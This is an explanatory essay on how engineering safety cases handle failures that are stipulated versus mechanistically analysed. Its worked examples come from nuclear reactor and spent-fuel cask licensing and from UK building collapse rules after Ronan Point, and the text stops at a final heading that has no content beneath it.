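# Stipulated and mechanistically analysed failures in safety cases, and when stipulation is justified

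## Safety cases and the two ways a failure enters them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Companies that run nuclear plants or build aircraft write them before operating systems that could kill people, and some safety engineers now want developers of advanced AI systems to do the same. Much of any safety case concerns failures, such as a pipe cracking, a sensor sticking or someone opening the wrong valve.

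Engineers can bring a failure into a safety case in two ways. They can analyse it, using physics, tests or operating records to work out how it would come about, and reason from that chain of causes (the mechanism). Or they can stipulate it, which means assuming that it happens, without explaining how, and asking what follows. Nuclear engineers often call a stipulated failure "non-mechanistic" or "hypothetical".

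An imaginary storage tank holds 1,000 cubic metres of a polluting liquid, inside a containment wall that could hold 1,100. Engineers can calculate when corrosion will eat through the tank. They can also skip that calculation, suppose that the tank empties, and check whether the wall would hold the liquid. Both methods belong in a safety case, and neither can replace the other.

### The parts of a safety case

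In the United Kingdom, the company that holds the licence for a nuclear site writes and owns the safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge it. The licence requires the company to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's guide for these inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), does not prescribe a format, but it does specify the main purpose of a case, which is to give the company what it needs to run the plant safely. A finished case therefore has to provide practical instructions, such as how full a tank may be, who measures its wall, and how often.

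A safety case uses arguments and evidence to support its claims. A claim is a statement that can be shown to be true or false, such as "the tank wall will stay thick enough for the next ten years". The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it might be that the wall needs a certain thickness to carry the load and that corrosion removes metal slowly and steadily. The evidence is the facts the argument relies on, such as thickness measurements and laboratory tests of the steel. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and ONR expects the most important claims to have several lines of argument supported by different types of evidence. Its inspectors should also be wary of a case that offers plenty of evidence but never states what the evidence is for.

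*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, and write safety requirements. They check that the requirements deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, then build it and verify that it meets the specification. The eighth step is the safety case, which supports the decision to let the system operate.

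Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that was caused by a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to failures in the earlier check that the requirements cover the hazards. Their worst example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. If they are right, engineers are good at showing that a system copes with the failures they have listed but much worse at completing the list, which is a large part of the appeal of stipulation.

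### Faults, barriers and the design basis

A failure mode is a way a part can fail, such as a valve sticking open, sticking shut or leaking. An initiating event is the first departure from normal operation that could lead to an accident, and a fault sequence is that event and whatever else then goes wrong. A barrier is anything that stops a failure from causing harm, such as the steel of the tank or the wall around it.

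Designers put several barriers in a row so that when one fails the next compensates, an arrangement called defence in depth. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, lists five levels, each of which has a counterpart at the tank. Generous design margins prevent failures (thick plate). Instruments and alarms catch abnormal conditions before they escalate (a level gauge, regular inspection). Safety measures control the faults that the designers foresaw (the containment wall). Further measures limit a severe accident (pumps and floating booms), and emergency plans reduce the harm from whatever escapes (a warning to people downstream). However, a glossary of risk terms for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports no consensus on what defence in depth means and gives no single official definition.

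No plant can withstand everything, so designers define a design basis, the set of events that the system must be able to withstand. The nuclear industry defines this set partly by numerical limits. Under the ONR draft, a company may leave out faults within the plant that it expects to occur less than about once in 100,000 years, though it must still show by other means that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Events outside the design basis do occur, such as the tsunami that struck the Fukushima plant in 2011, which was larger than the one its designers had provided for.

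### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

Deterministic analysis tests whether the system can withstand a given event. Analysts assume the event has happened, work out what follows, and compare the outcome with a limit. ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) describes the nuclear version, which involves no calculation of risk. Confidence comes from making assumptions that are unfavourable to the plant. Under ONR's 2026 draft, analysts also assume the worst single failure anywhere in the safety measures they rely on, the worst permitted combination of equipment out for maintenance, and the most onerous starting state that the operating rules allow. They use figures that err on the safe side, and may not count on helpful behaviour from equipment that has no safety role.

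The limits in that draft are stricter for common faults than for rare ones. For people outside the site, the highest acceptable dose is 1 millisievert for faults with a likelihood above 1 in 1,000 a year, and 100 millisieverts for faults between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year.

In probabilistic analysis, analysts gather the fault sequences, estimate how often each would happen and how bad the results would be, and combine these estimates to assess the risk from the whole plant. ONR wants best-estimate figures, which aim at accuracy, wherever analysts can get them. This makes sense, because mixing pessimistic and realistic figures across branches would make the wrong branch look dangerous. For plants with the greatest hazards, a separate severe accident analysis covers what happens once the safety measures have failed. ONR treats these methods as complementary, so meeting the probabilistic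 targets does not excuse a company from the deterministic rules, or vice versa.

Deterministic and probabilistic studies can each include both stipulated and analysed failures. For example, a deterministic study can begin from an event whose causes engineers understand thoroughly, and a probabilistic study can use an assumed frequency.

### Working out a mechanism

The tank wall is 10 mm thick and needs 4 mm to carry the load, so it can lose 6 mm. At 0.2 mm a year, corrosion takes 30 years to remove that much.

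Besides the date, the mechanism predicts a thickness of 8 mm after ten years, which an inspector can check. If the gauge shows 7 mm, the true rate has been 0.3 mm a year and the tank has 10 years left instead of 20. These predictions make it easy to plan inspections. But the analysis covers only corrosion, so the 30-year figure doesn't account for a bad weld, a reversing lorry, an earthquake or an operator who overfills the tank.

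Engineers therefore search for other mechanisms systematically. In failure modes and effects analysis, which works upwards from the parts, the team lists every component and records how it could fail, what might cause the failure, what effect it would have, and how anyone would notice. At the tank, the list would include a level gauge that reads low, leading someone to pump in too much, and a drain valve in the containment wall that a worker opens to let rainwater out and forgets to close. The open valve does no harm until the tank leaks, when it makes the wall useless. An extended version of the analysis also ranks the failures by severity. ONR names several companion methods, including hazard and operability studies, in which a team considers, for each part of a process, what would happen if it departed from its intended state. One technique may not be enough to show that the list of failures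 is complete.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome. The analyst writes the outcome at the top, asks what would cause it, and keeps asking until the answers are simple events with known frequencies. Branches join at AND gates, where every event below must occur, or at OR gates, where any one is enough. For example, for liquid to leave the site, the tank must leak AND the containment must fail. The containment fails if the drain valve is open OR the wall has a crack.

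Suppose that a large leak occurs once in 1,000 years, that the valve is open 1 per cent of the time, and that the wall has a crack 0.1 per cent of the time. The small chance that valve and wall are both faulty hardly matters, so the analyst adds across the OR gate and multiplies across the AND gate:

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.001) = 0.000011 a year, or about once in 90,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the leak and the failed containment are independent. Suppose an earthquake strong enough to split the tank and crack the wall together strikes once in 10,000 years. That earthquake would add 0.0001 a year to the total, nine times as much as everything else in the tree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the total includes it only if somebody thinks to add a branch for it.

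### Assuming the failure instead

A stipulated failure is one that a safety case assumes without explaining what would cause it. The conclusions drawn from it must hold without such an explanation. Engineers who stipulate a failure claim only that if it happens, the harm will stay within the limit. They make no claim about how likely the failure is, or even whether it is possible.

A safety case can assume that a tank empties at once, without analysing why. If the tank held 1,000 cubic metres and the wall around it can hold 1,100, the full volume fits whether the cause was corrosion, a bad weld, a lorry collision or something nobody has thought of. ONR allows for this kind of reasoning. Where the frequency of a fault remains very uncertain, an inspector may be able to reach a judgement by concentrating on its consequences.

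The engineers give up everything they learned from the mechanism. Comparing 1,000 with 1,100 does not show when to inspect the tank, what to look for, or whether thicker plate would be worth the cost. If a company relied on this comparison alone, it could let the tank rust through and the calculation would still be correct.

"Whatever the cause" also requires that the consequences depend only on the failure, not on its cause. The lorry that punctures the tank leaves the far side of the wall standing, but the earthquake may bring it down. The assumption that the wall is intact would then be false just when it matters.

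A stipulated failure has to state how fast and in which direction the liquid escapes and what is already behind the wall, as well as how much escapes. Suppose the tank is 10 m high and the wall 1.5 m. At rest, 1,000 cubic metres would stand about 1.4 m deep inside the wall, just below the top. But if the side of the tank gives way suddenly, a column of liquid 10 m high collapses, picks up speed and runs up the wall, and some of it goes over the top. "The tank empties at once" and "the tank empties within a day" are therefore different stipulations, and comparing volumes is enough only for the second.

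### What can be stipulated

Engineers can stipulate the cause of a failure, the event itself, the extent of the damage, or the probability, and what they still have to analyse depends on which they stipulate.

| What the engineers assume | At the tank | What they still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | A lorry hits the tank at 30 km/h | Whether the steel tears, how much escapes, whether the wall holds it |
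| The event | The side of the tank splits open | How fast the liquid leaves, how much of it, whether the wall holds it |
| The extent of damage | All 1,000 cubic metres leave at once | Whether the wall holds it |
| The probability | The tank fails once in 10,000 years | What a failure would do, and whether the total risk is acceptable |

In the first three rows, each assumption covers more of the accident than the one before, leaving less to calculate. Reactor engineers have stipulated events, such as a large pipe breaking cleanly in two (the "guillotine" break), and extents of damage, as in the maximum hypothetical accidents of reactor licensing. An assumed probability is different because it supplies a missing number in a calculation rather than describing an accident.

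Most real safety cases combine stipulated and mechanistically analysed failures. One example is the case for dry storage casks, the heavy containers in which power companies keep spent reactor fuel on concrete pads. *Structural Evaluation*, a chapter of the NRC's 2020 *Standard Review Plan for Spent Fuel Dry Storage Systems and Facilities*, tells reviewers to expect an analysis of a cask tipping over even where its supports are there to prevent that. Applicants must also show that an earthquake would not tip the cask, but they still analyse the fall, which the chapter calls "non-mechanistic".

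The tip-over analysis for a cask assumes the initial failure, then uses ordinary mechanics to work out the consequences carefully. The NRC accepts a starting point in which the cask is balanced on its lower corner, with no initial velocity and about to tip over, without any explanation of how it got there. Applicants then calculate how sharply the cask decelerates when it hits the pad, and what that does to the basket that holds the fuel. They may treat the pad as perfectly rigid, which overstates the force of the impact, or let it deform. If they let it deform, the NRC wants them to consider that concrete hardens with age, gaining about 65 per cent in compressive strength on average, because a harder pad makes the impact more severe. The NRC also has criteria for checking the computer model, which it derived from tests that drove solid steel billets into concrete pads at low speed.

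A safety case can also analyse how a failure begins and stipulate what follows. Engineers could analyse the tank's corrosion down to the critical 4 mm and then assume that all its contents escape at once. A real tank might only leak slowly at a seam, but predicting how a crack would spread is difficult, and they have little reason to try if the containment wall can hold the whole volume. It is usually more informative to ask whether anyone has explained each step in a sequence than to ask whether a whole safety case is "mechanistic".

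### Neighbouring ideas

Several other moves in a safety case resemble stipulation, and engineers do not always keep them apart.

A conservative parameter value changes a number in the analysis but not the failure mechanism. If the engineers assume a corrosion rate of 0.3 mm a year, the tank's calculated life falls from 30 years to 20, but the mechanism is still corrosion. Conservative assumptions add up quickly, and if the engineers also raise the required thickness to 5 mm, the calculated life drops to under 17 years. ONR asks for conservatism without undue pessimism because an overly pessimistic case also misleads the people who use it to make decisions.

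A worst case is the most severe member of a set, so the term means little unless the set is specified. Design basis analysis uses the term "most onerous initial operating state" well because the operating rules define the set. If the rules limit the tank's contents to 1,000 cubic metres, the worst permitted state is a tank holding that amount. An overfilled tank would be worse, but it falls outside the set. Analysts can reach a worst case by entirely mechanistic reasoning, and they can also stipulate a mild failure, such as the escape of half the contents.

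A bounding case must have consequences at least as bad as those of every case it stands for, and somebody has to show that it does. Total loss of a tank's contents releases more liquid than any smaller leak, but its consequences are not always worse. For example, if a full 10 m tank has a small hole 6 m up its side, and the containment wall is 8 m away and 1.5 m high, the jet is still about 2 m above the ground when it reaches the wall, ignoring friction. The jet therefore passes over the wall and leaves the site, whereas the larger spill would stay on the site if the liquid came out slowly. When analysts let one sequence represent a group of faults in a probabilistic study, ONR expects the modelling to bound every fault in the group, and the group's frequency to be the sum of theirs. Otherwise, a company could make its risks look smaller by changing how it groups the faults.

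In a sensitivity test, analysts change an input to see how much the answer changes. At 0.1 mm a year the tank lasts 60 years, and at 0.4 mm it lasts 15. The analysts don't claim that either rate is the real one, and the tank does not have to pass at both. They can also use such tests to look for a cliff edge, where a small change in conditions makes the consequences much worse. The containment may have one. About 14 cm of standing rainwater uses up its spare 100 cubic metres, and with any more, liquid would spill over the wall if the tank emptied. The spill would be modest if the wall is concrete, but if it is an earth bank, the overflow can cut through it and release the rest of the liquid.

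Dismissing a failure as not credible is the opposite of stipulating it, because it removes the failure from the safety case, or at least from the part that sets the design. ONR wants a justification for every exclusion, and notes that the justification may need as much support as the analysis it replaces, or more. For the gravest accidents at large nuclear plants, ONR's draft allows exclusion only if the sequence is physically impossible, or if the design makes it extremely unlikely and the company can show this with high confidence.

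The weak form of dismissal is to call an event unlikely without supporting the claim. NRC's *NMSS-0021* reports that inspections found this at American gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium. These plants follow a double contingency rule, under which at least two unlikely and independent things must go wrong before an accidental chain reaction can occur. The plants had counted "unlikely events" as one of the two without setting up any specific controls to make those events unlikely. If the engineers had stipulated the event, they would have had to show that the other safeguard could prevent a chain reaction by itself.

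## Assumed accidents meant to be worse than any credible one

Engineers can save a lot of work by assuming a single accident that bounds all the credible ones. If the plant can withstand it, they don't have to analyse each of the others in full. The US nuclear regulator licenses small reactors partly on this basis, and it has companies analyse storage cask falls even when nobody expects the casks to fall.

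### The bounding condition

Call the assumed accident S. It covers a set of credible accidents only if both of these statements are true of every accident c in the set:

- For each harm that the safety case measures, harm(S) ≥ harm(c).
- For each barrier that the safety case relies on, load(S) ≥ load(c).

Comparing the harms of S and c would be enough in principle, because a broken barrier shows up as extra harm. But engineers usually calculate the harm from S with the barriers intact, so their figure covers c only if c leaves them intact too. At the storage tank, a slow loss of all 1,000 cubic metres would stay inside the containment wall. If a fire spills only 50 cubic metres but also burns out the sealant in the wall's joints, those 50 cubic metres reach the river.

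Both inequalities have c on one side, so nobody can check them without knowing something about c. Sometimes an upper bound on c is enough, as with the tank, which cannot spill more than it holds. But such bounds are often too high to be useful. A reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it contains, but a plant that had to withstand the release of everything might never get a licence. Engineers therefore assume that some smaller fraction escapes, and they need analysis to give them reason to believe that no credible accident would release more.

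### The maximum hypothetical accident

NUREG-1537 is the NRC's 1996 guidance on licensing research and test reactors, the small reactors that universities and laboratories use. Applicants have to analyse a "maximum hypothetical accident", usually a release of fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms), with consequences worse than those of any accident they consider credible. Since nobody expects this accident to happen, the NRC requires an analysis of its consequences but not of the initiating event or the details of the scenario.

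The accident depends on the type of reactor. For a TRIGA, a common design whose core sits in a pool of water, one fuel element loses its cladding (the metal skin that holds the fission products in) while hanging in air. For some reactors below 2 megawatts, the cladding comes off one face of one fuel plate. In more powerful reactors some of the fuel melts, and applicants may or may not specify how. *NUREG-1537, Part 2* (1996), the NRC's guidance for reviewers, makes the rest of the TRIGA scenario pessimistic by assuming that the element has just come out of the most intense part of the core after a long run at full power, and that the fission products collected under its cladding escape rapidly. However, the building's ventilation and filters still work as designed.

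Damage to one fuel element is a small accident, so it can stand for the worst accident only if nothing credible would damage more fuel. Applicants have to establish this by ordinary analysis. The NRC lists eight other families of accident, including a sudden surge in the chain reaction, loss of coolant, a failed experiment, loss of electrical power, and external events such as earthquakes. Applicants must find the most severe event in each family, analyse it quantitatively, and justify leaving out any event they reject. Reviewers then check that the fuel stays intact through credible losses of coolant and power. The NRC doesn't require applicants to calculate probabilities, which saves them real work, but of the nine kinds of accident, only the assumed one can be left unexplained.

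The loss of coolant also shows why S has to be at least as bad as any credible accident for each harm separately. When the pool drains, the core loses its shielding. Gamma rays then reach anyone standing above it, and scattered rays reach people on the floor of the reactor room. This can happen without any fission products escaping, so analysing an accident chosen for its airborne release may not account for this dose. The NRC guidance therefore treats direct radiation from a drained pool as a separate calculation.

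Assumptions about the accident can become rules for running the reactor. If the applicant calculates the release assuming the reactor runs five hours a day, five days a week, the NRC may make that timetable a condition of the licence. Otherwise the core could build up more fission products than the hypothetical accident releases.

Regulators have been less certain about what dose to allow. The NRC has generally compared doses from research reactor accidents with its everyday radiation limits. In 1972 an appeal board considering Columbia University's reactor in New York called those limits unduly restrictive for an assumed accident and recommended separate ones. By 1996 the NRC staff had not found it necessary to write any, because most research reactors could meet the everyday limits. Reviewers may accept a hypothetical accident that exceeds the everyday limits, case by case. That flexibility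 is reasonable for an accident that isn't considered credible, but it makes a dose above the limits hard to interpret.

### Ten times the failed fuel

A calculation for the Transformational Challenge Reactor shows that an assumed accident can add little to an analysed one. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was designing this small helium-cooled reactor with 3D-printed parts in its core. It was meant to run for the equivalent of less than one day at full power. Its fuel consists of coated particles, which are tiny uranium kernels inside layers that trap fission products.

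In *TCR Postulated Accident and MHA Dose Assessment*, Fair and Huning (2021) calculated the doses from two accidents in which the helium escapes and stops circulating. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of the fuel had failed in the worst credible accident and 1.5 per cent in the maximum hypothetical accident.

The credible fraction depends on how many particles the laboratory tests under irradiation, because a short run of successes cannot rule out a low failure rate. If 2,000 particles all survived, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.0015. The hypothetical fraction is the credible one multiplied by ten and has no such basis in testing.

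To get from failed fuel to a dose, Fair and Huning began with the 1,675 radioactive substances that the core would contain after a day at full power. They narrowed these to the 85 that account for 99.5 per cent of the dose, assumed that everything in the failed fuel becomes airborne, and used a standard model of how a plume spreads downwind. The calculation amounts to this:

dose at distance x = f × [A₁d₁(x) + A₂d₂(x) + … + A₈₅d₈₅(x)]

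Here f is the failed fraction, each A is the amount of one substance in the core, and each d(x) is the dose a person at distance x would get per unit of that substance released. The failed fraction multiplies the whole bracket, so raising it tenfold raises every dose tenfold. Doses are in rem, and 1 rem is 10 millisieverts.

| | Worst credible accident | Maximum hypothetical accident |
|---|---|---|
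| Failed fuel fraction | 0.0015 | 0.015 |
| Ground-level release, dose at 100 m | 380 rem | 3,800 rem |
| Ground-level release, dose at 310 m | 43 rem | 427 rem |
| Ground-level release, dose at 930 m | 3.9 rem | 39 rem |
| Release from the stack, dose at 930 m | 0.0097 rem | 0.097 rem |

A person at the nearest point outside the laboratory's site, 930 m from the reactor, would receive 2,600 rem if the whole core escaped at ground level. The safety case therefore could not assume a release of the whole core.

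Oak Ridge belongs to the US Department of Energy, whose standard DOE-STD-3009 supplies the guideline values. *TCR Input to NUREG-1537 Process for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (Huning, Fair and colleagues, 2021) explains that a dose to the public above 25 rem requires the reactor to have controls of the highest safety grade. Designers should consider these controls if the dose is between 5 and 25 rem. The credible accident gives a dose of 3.9 rem, which is below both thresholds. The hypothetical accident gives 39 rem, more than one and a half times the upper threshold.

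Fair and Huning conclude from the 3.9 rem dose that the reactor needs no safety-grade equipment to protect the public. They follow the standard, which applies its guideline only to plausible accidents. But this means the hypothetical accident has no effect on the choice of equipment. They report its doses without comparing them with the guideline.

The comparison would have been informative, because the result for the hypothetical accident depends on how much of the release leaks out of the building before it reaches the stack. The stack carries the gases up and away, so a release from it gives a dose at 930 m about 400 times lower than a release at ground level. On the figures in the table, the dose at 930 m from the hypothetical accident stays below 25 rem if less than about 64 per cent of the release escapes at ground level. For workers in the control room, 310 m away, the guideline is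 100 rem. The credible accident meets it even if the whole release escapes at ground level, but the hypothetical one meets it only if less than about 23 per cent does. If the laboratory had designed for the hypothetical accident, it would have had to rely on the building to keep most of the release from escaping at ground level.

The tenfold margin covers errors of up to a factor of ten in the failed fraction, whatever their cause, but does not obviously cover anything else. Fair and Huning assume that even in the hypothetical accident, the reactor still gets rid of its heat and the chain reaction stays under control. If either function failed, the fuel might get hotter and more particles might break, and multiplying by ten does not establish that the total would stay below 1.5 per cent. Confidence that both functions would keep working has to come from the design, which Huning and colleagues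 describe in mechanistic terms. Heat leaves the core by conduction and radiation if the active cooling stops, and the chain reaction weakens as the core warms up.

Huning and colleagues also point out that the two sets of rules overlap awkwardly. The energy department wants an analysis of plausible accidents in which the controls meant to limit the harm do not work, and NUREG-1537 requires a hypothetical accident that is worse still. It is hard to see what could be worse than an accident in which the safeguards have already failed. Huning and colleagues suggest that the plausible accident should remain physically meaningful and assume that the design's passive features, such as the particle coatings, still work, while the hypothetical accident tests those features by supposing that they fail in a way nobody finds believable.

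### Temperatures that no accident would produce

The reactor developer Kairos Power used the same guidance for Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. In April 2023, its engineers explained their hypothetical accident to a subcommittee of the independent committee that reviews reactor safety for the regulator. The transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Kairos Power Licensing Subcommittee* (2023), includes the company's case and the members' objections.

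Kairos stipulated a temperature history, with one curve for the fuel and another for the salt. Both curves have an unnatural boxy shape and stay high for longer than Kairos expects in any real accident. Kairos did not model what would cause these temperatures. The rest of the analysis is mostly mechanistic. Fission products diffuse out of fuel particles that were already defective, some evaporate from the salt, and the gases pass into the building and drift out at ground level.

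The company then added further pessimistic assumptions. It treated all the fuel in the salt as being at the assumed temperature at once. It counted twice the fission products that would have leaked into the salt during normal running, once in the salt and once in the fuel. It also assumed that the graphite in the core absorbs tritium (radioactive hydrogen) throughout the reactor's life and releases almost all of it within tens of hours. Such assumptions can have drawbacks when they accumulate, but the calculated dose was still well within the reference values for test reactors.

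Kairos had not yet calculated doses for the credible accidents. It proposed to group them, set limits on a few important quantities in each group, and show that an accident within those limits would do less harm than the hypothetical one. It would supply the numbers with its application for an operating licence. NRC staff also planned to wait until then to decide whether the assumed temperatures exceeded the credible ones. At the construction stage, harm(S) ≥ harm(c) was therefore a commitment that the unfinished design would have to meet. This is a sensible way to give designers a target, but a mistake found after construction would be expensive to correct.

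Joy Rempe, a member of the committee, raised one possible mistake. Air getting into the hot reactor could react with the graphite to make carbon monoxide, which can burn. She had found no estimate of how much gas would form and no system for dealing with it, and she wanted rough calculations done "before you pour concrete". Kairos replied that it was building models and would cover the matter in the operating licence application. David Petti, who chaired the meeting, recalled studies of helium-cooled reactors in which the gas was usually too dilute to burn. The same may well be true of Hermes, but a fire could damage barriers in ways a temperature curve does not represent. Kairos also said it would separately analyse fuel above the surface of the salt.

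Another member, Ronald Ballinger, noticed that the assumed temperatures reached the upper limit for the stainless steel, where the metal can slowly stretch under load. Kairos answered that it had designed the accident to maximise the release of radioactive material, not to test the vessel, and that it had committed to keeping the real vessel cooler. The hypothetical accident therefore covers only the radiation dose, and the strength of the vessel needs a separate analysis. Someone who read only the term "maximum hypothetical accident" could easily assume that it covered both.

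It can be hard to tell which assumption is the pessimistic one. Petti asked whether putting the tritium in the graphite was conservative, since it escapes more easily from the salt. Kairos had checked, and found that the graphite would hold so much more tritium that it made the larger contribution. The committee's consultant, Stephen Schultz, questioned whether a release at ground level was the worst choice, and Kairos said it had relied on an earlier NRC approval of that assumption without modelling the alternative. The Oak Ridge figures suggest that ground level is worse, at least at distances of a few hundred metres. According to the NRC transcript, one Kairos engineer said during the meeting that the calculation included tritium from lithium impurities in the graphite, and another then explained that it did not. The assumed accident therefore left out a source of tritium, although it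 was designed to be as bad as possible. Kairos expects the omitted amount to be small.

The approach has also been used for a larger plant. NRC's *Advanced Safety Evaluation for Hermes 2* (2024) applies the criteria in NUREG-1537 to two reactors, each producing 35 megawatts of heat, with a shared turbine to generate electricity. The NRC staff found the safety margin adequate and recommended that the Commission make the findings needed for construction permits.

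### The cask that tips over for no reason

The assumed tip-over of a dry storage cask differs from these reactor accidents because it puts a mechanical load on the barriers. A honeycomb basket holds the spent fuel inside a sealed steel canister, which is surrounded by a thick outer shell of steel and concrete. The basket's main safety function is to prevent a chain reaction by fixing the spacing of the fuel and absorbing neutrons.

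In December 2022, NRC inspectors visited the factory in Camden, New Jersey, where Holtec makes its HI-STORM 100 and HI-STORM FW casks. They found that Holtec had introduced four new basket designs without the required NRC approval. NRC staff first judged the safety significance to be low, after a preliminary review of Holtec's tip-over results, which showed the baskets surviving more or less intact.

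That judgement changed when the staff reviewed two more basket designs that Holtec had submitted for approval. They found calculated stresses above the point at which the metal would fracture, and anomalies that suggested errors on the unsafe side in the structural model. Some of the same problems affected the four designs already in use. *Safety Determination of a Potential Structural Failure of the Fuel Basket* (Rivera-Varona, 2024) reports that the staff could no longer conclude that the baskets would hold.

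They needed to know whether the loaded casks required immediate action, so they assumed that the basket fails as well, rather than first asking for a better analysis of the baskets. In this scenario the fuel shifts, its cladding breaks, and some of the fuel crumbles to rubble at the bottom or side of the canister. They then asked whether the remaining barriers would keep the consequences small.

| Step in the argument | How the staff treated it | Grounds |
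|---|---|---|
| The cask tips over | Stipulated | None needed |
| The basket fails and some fuel crumbles | Stipulated | Holtec's analysis could not rule it out |
| The canister stays sealed and dry | Analysed | Holtec's tip-over calculations, reviewed by the staff |
| The rubble cannot sustain a chain reaction | Analysed | Known physical limits, compared with the fuel in the cask |
| Heat does not breach the canister | Judged from partial analysis | The fuel gives off the same total heat, and steel tolerates hot spots |
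| The dose at the site boundary barely changes | Judged | The fall damages only a small part of the shielding |

The argument about the chain reaction is the best part of the case. Water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium, so dry fuel is far less reactive than wet fuel. The staff used earlier Oak Ridge work by Forsberg and colleagues, who calculated that a dry sphere of pure uranium metal would, in theory, need at least 5.4 per cent uranium-235 to sustain a chain reaction. Even at that level, the sphere would have to be extremely large. The fuel in the casks started below 5 per cent and has since been partly used up. It is also an oxide, which is less reactive than the metal, and neutron absorber from the broken basket would be mixed into the rubble. The staff therefore did not have to predict where the pieces would land.

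The staff had less analysis to rely on for heat, because Holtec had analysed a cask full of crumbled fuel standing upright but not one lying on its side. They reasoned that the total heat would be unchanged, so the average gas temperature and the pressure in the canister would stay much the same. Rubble might create hot spots where the canister touches the outer shell, but stainless steel can withstand very high temperatures. This reasoning is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than a calculation for a cask on its side.

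The argument about dry fuel applies only if the canister does not crack and let water in. Rivera-Varona reports that the staff found no problems with the canister in Holtec's tip-over analyses. But those analyses came from the same submission in which the staff had found signs of modelling errors, and Rivera-Varona does not discuss whether the errors could affect the canister. A canister may be much easier to model than a honeycomb basket. Still, after assuming that the basket fails, the staff had to rely on the calculation for the canister instead.

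The tip-over was also supposed to cover other accidents. Holtec had shown that earthquakes, tornadoes and floods would not knock the casks over, but it had not specifically analysed what they would do to the baskets, since the fall would be worse. Passing a bounding test shows that a basket would survive the milder accidents the test covers, but failing it leaves open whether the basket would survive them. The staff therefore had to argue separately that natural events would put much smaller loads on the baskets and were unlikely to break them. As a second argument, they assumed that the baskets failed in those events too, and relied again on the dry canister.

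The staff concluded that a basket failure would have very low safety significance and that the loaded casks needed no immediate action. They used this conclusion to decide how seriously to treat Holtec's violations, not to approve the baskets. They accepted that workers might be unable to recover the fuel one assembly at a time, although they could still remove the whole canister, and that radiation close to a fallen cask might rise. A licence application would have to address these losses.

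The argument also does not cover loading. When workers put spent fuel into a canister inside the plant's fuel building, the canister is wet, and the basket must keep its shape to prevent a chain reaction. Assuming that the basket fails during loading would remove the barrier that the safety case relies on. The staff did not expect loading to put enough force on the basket to damage it, but each plant has to support this claim about how the basket behaves with an analysis of its own equipment and procedures.

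## Assuming that a part or function is lost, whatever the cause

Engineers can also assume that one part or function has failed and check whether the rest of the system stays safe without it. Unlike with a maximum hypothetical accident, they don't have to show that this failure is worse than every credible accident. As with the emptied storage tank, the cause doesn't matter as long as every cause requires the same response. If a cooling pump stops, the plant needs another pump, whether a bearing seized or someone threw the wrong switch.

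Engineers who assume a loss whatever its cause don't need a complete list of causes, but they must decide how much to assume is lost. Building rules usually require them to assume the loss of one column or wall, aviation and nuclear rules one component, and an older American rule a reactor's power supply for a few hours. In each case, real accidents have caused greater losses than the rule required.

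### Ronan Point and the missing wall

In May 1968, a gas explosion on the eighteenth floor of Ronan Point, a tower block in east London, blew out a load-bearing wall. New Steel Construction's *Collapse rules progress to a higher level* recounts how the corner of the building then failed progressively over its whole height. The floors above lost their support and fell, and their weight broke the floors below. The tenant whose cooker had set off the explosion survived, but four other people died.

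England became the first country to deal with this kind of collapse explicitly in its building standards, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *UFC 4-023-03* (2005), and the IRA's bombing campaign later gave it a further reason to do so. The law now requires that an accident should not make a building collapse to an extent disproportionate to the cause. The UK government's *Approved Document A* (2013) explains how to comply. It sorts buildings into classes by the likely consequences of a collapse:

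| Class | Examples | What the guidance asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Houses of up to 4 storeys, farm buildings | Usually nothing beyond the ordinary structural rules |
| 2a | Flats, offices and hotels of up to 4 storeys | Horizontal ties, or floors anchored to the walls |
| 2b | Flats, offices and hotels of 5 to 15 storeys | Horizontal and vertical ties, or a check with supporting members removed |
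| 3 | Taller buildings, grandstands for more than 5,000 people, buildings that contain hazardous substances | A systematic risk assessment |

Ties are continuous strips of reinforcement or strong connections that hold the floors, beams and columns together, so that a damaged part can hang from its neighbours. Engineers who use ties don't have to assume any particular loss.

The alternative for class 2b is "notional removal". Engineers remove, on paper, each supporting column, each beam that carries a column, and each length of load-bearing wall, one at a time in every storey. For each removal, they work out whether the building stays up and how much floor might collapse. The area at risk in any storey must not exceed 15 per cent of that storey or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, and the damage must not spread beyond the adjacent storeys. The limit is therefore 75 square metres on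 a floor of 500 square metres, and 100 on any floor larger than about 667.

If removing a member would cause more damage than this, the engineers must design it as a "key element" that can withstand a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, applied horizontally and vertically, in one direction at a time, together with the building's other design loads. The figure comes from estimates of the pressure in the Ronan Point explosion. On the face of a column 3 m high and 0.4 m wide, the force is about 41 kilonewtons. But the pressure also acts on anything attached to the column. If 3 m of wall panels are attached, and the panels and their fixings are strong enough to pass the load on, the force rises to 306 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 31 tonnes.

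In key element design, the engineers stipulate a pressure on the column instead of its loss, then analyse whether the column survives. This is much weaker protection against unforeseen causes. A fire, a bad connection or a larger explosion could still destroy the column, and the engineers already know that the collapse would then exceed the limit.

For class 3 buildings, the tallest and most hazardous, the guidance goes back to listing causes. The risk assessment must cover all the normal hazards that engineers can reasonably foresee, along with any abnormal ones. Notional removal may still be useful, but the government doesn't treat it as sufficient.

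### American rules for missing columns

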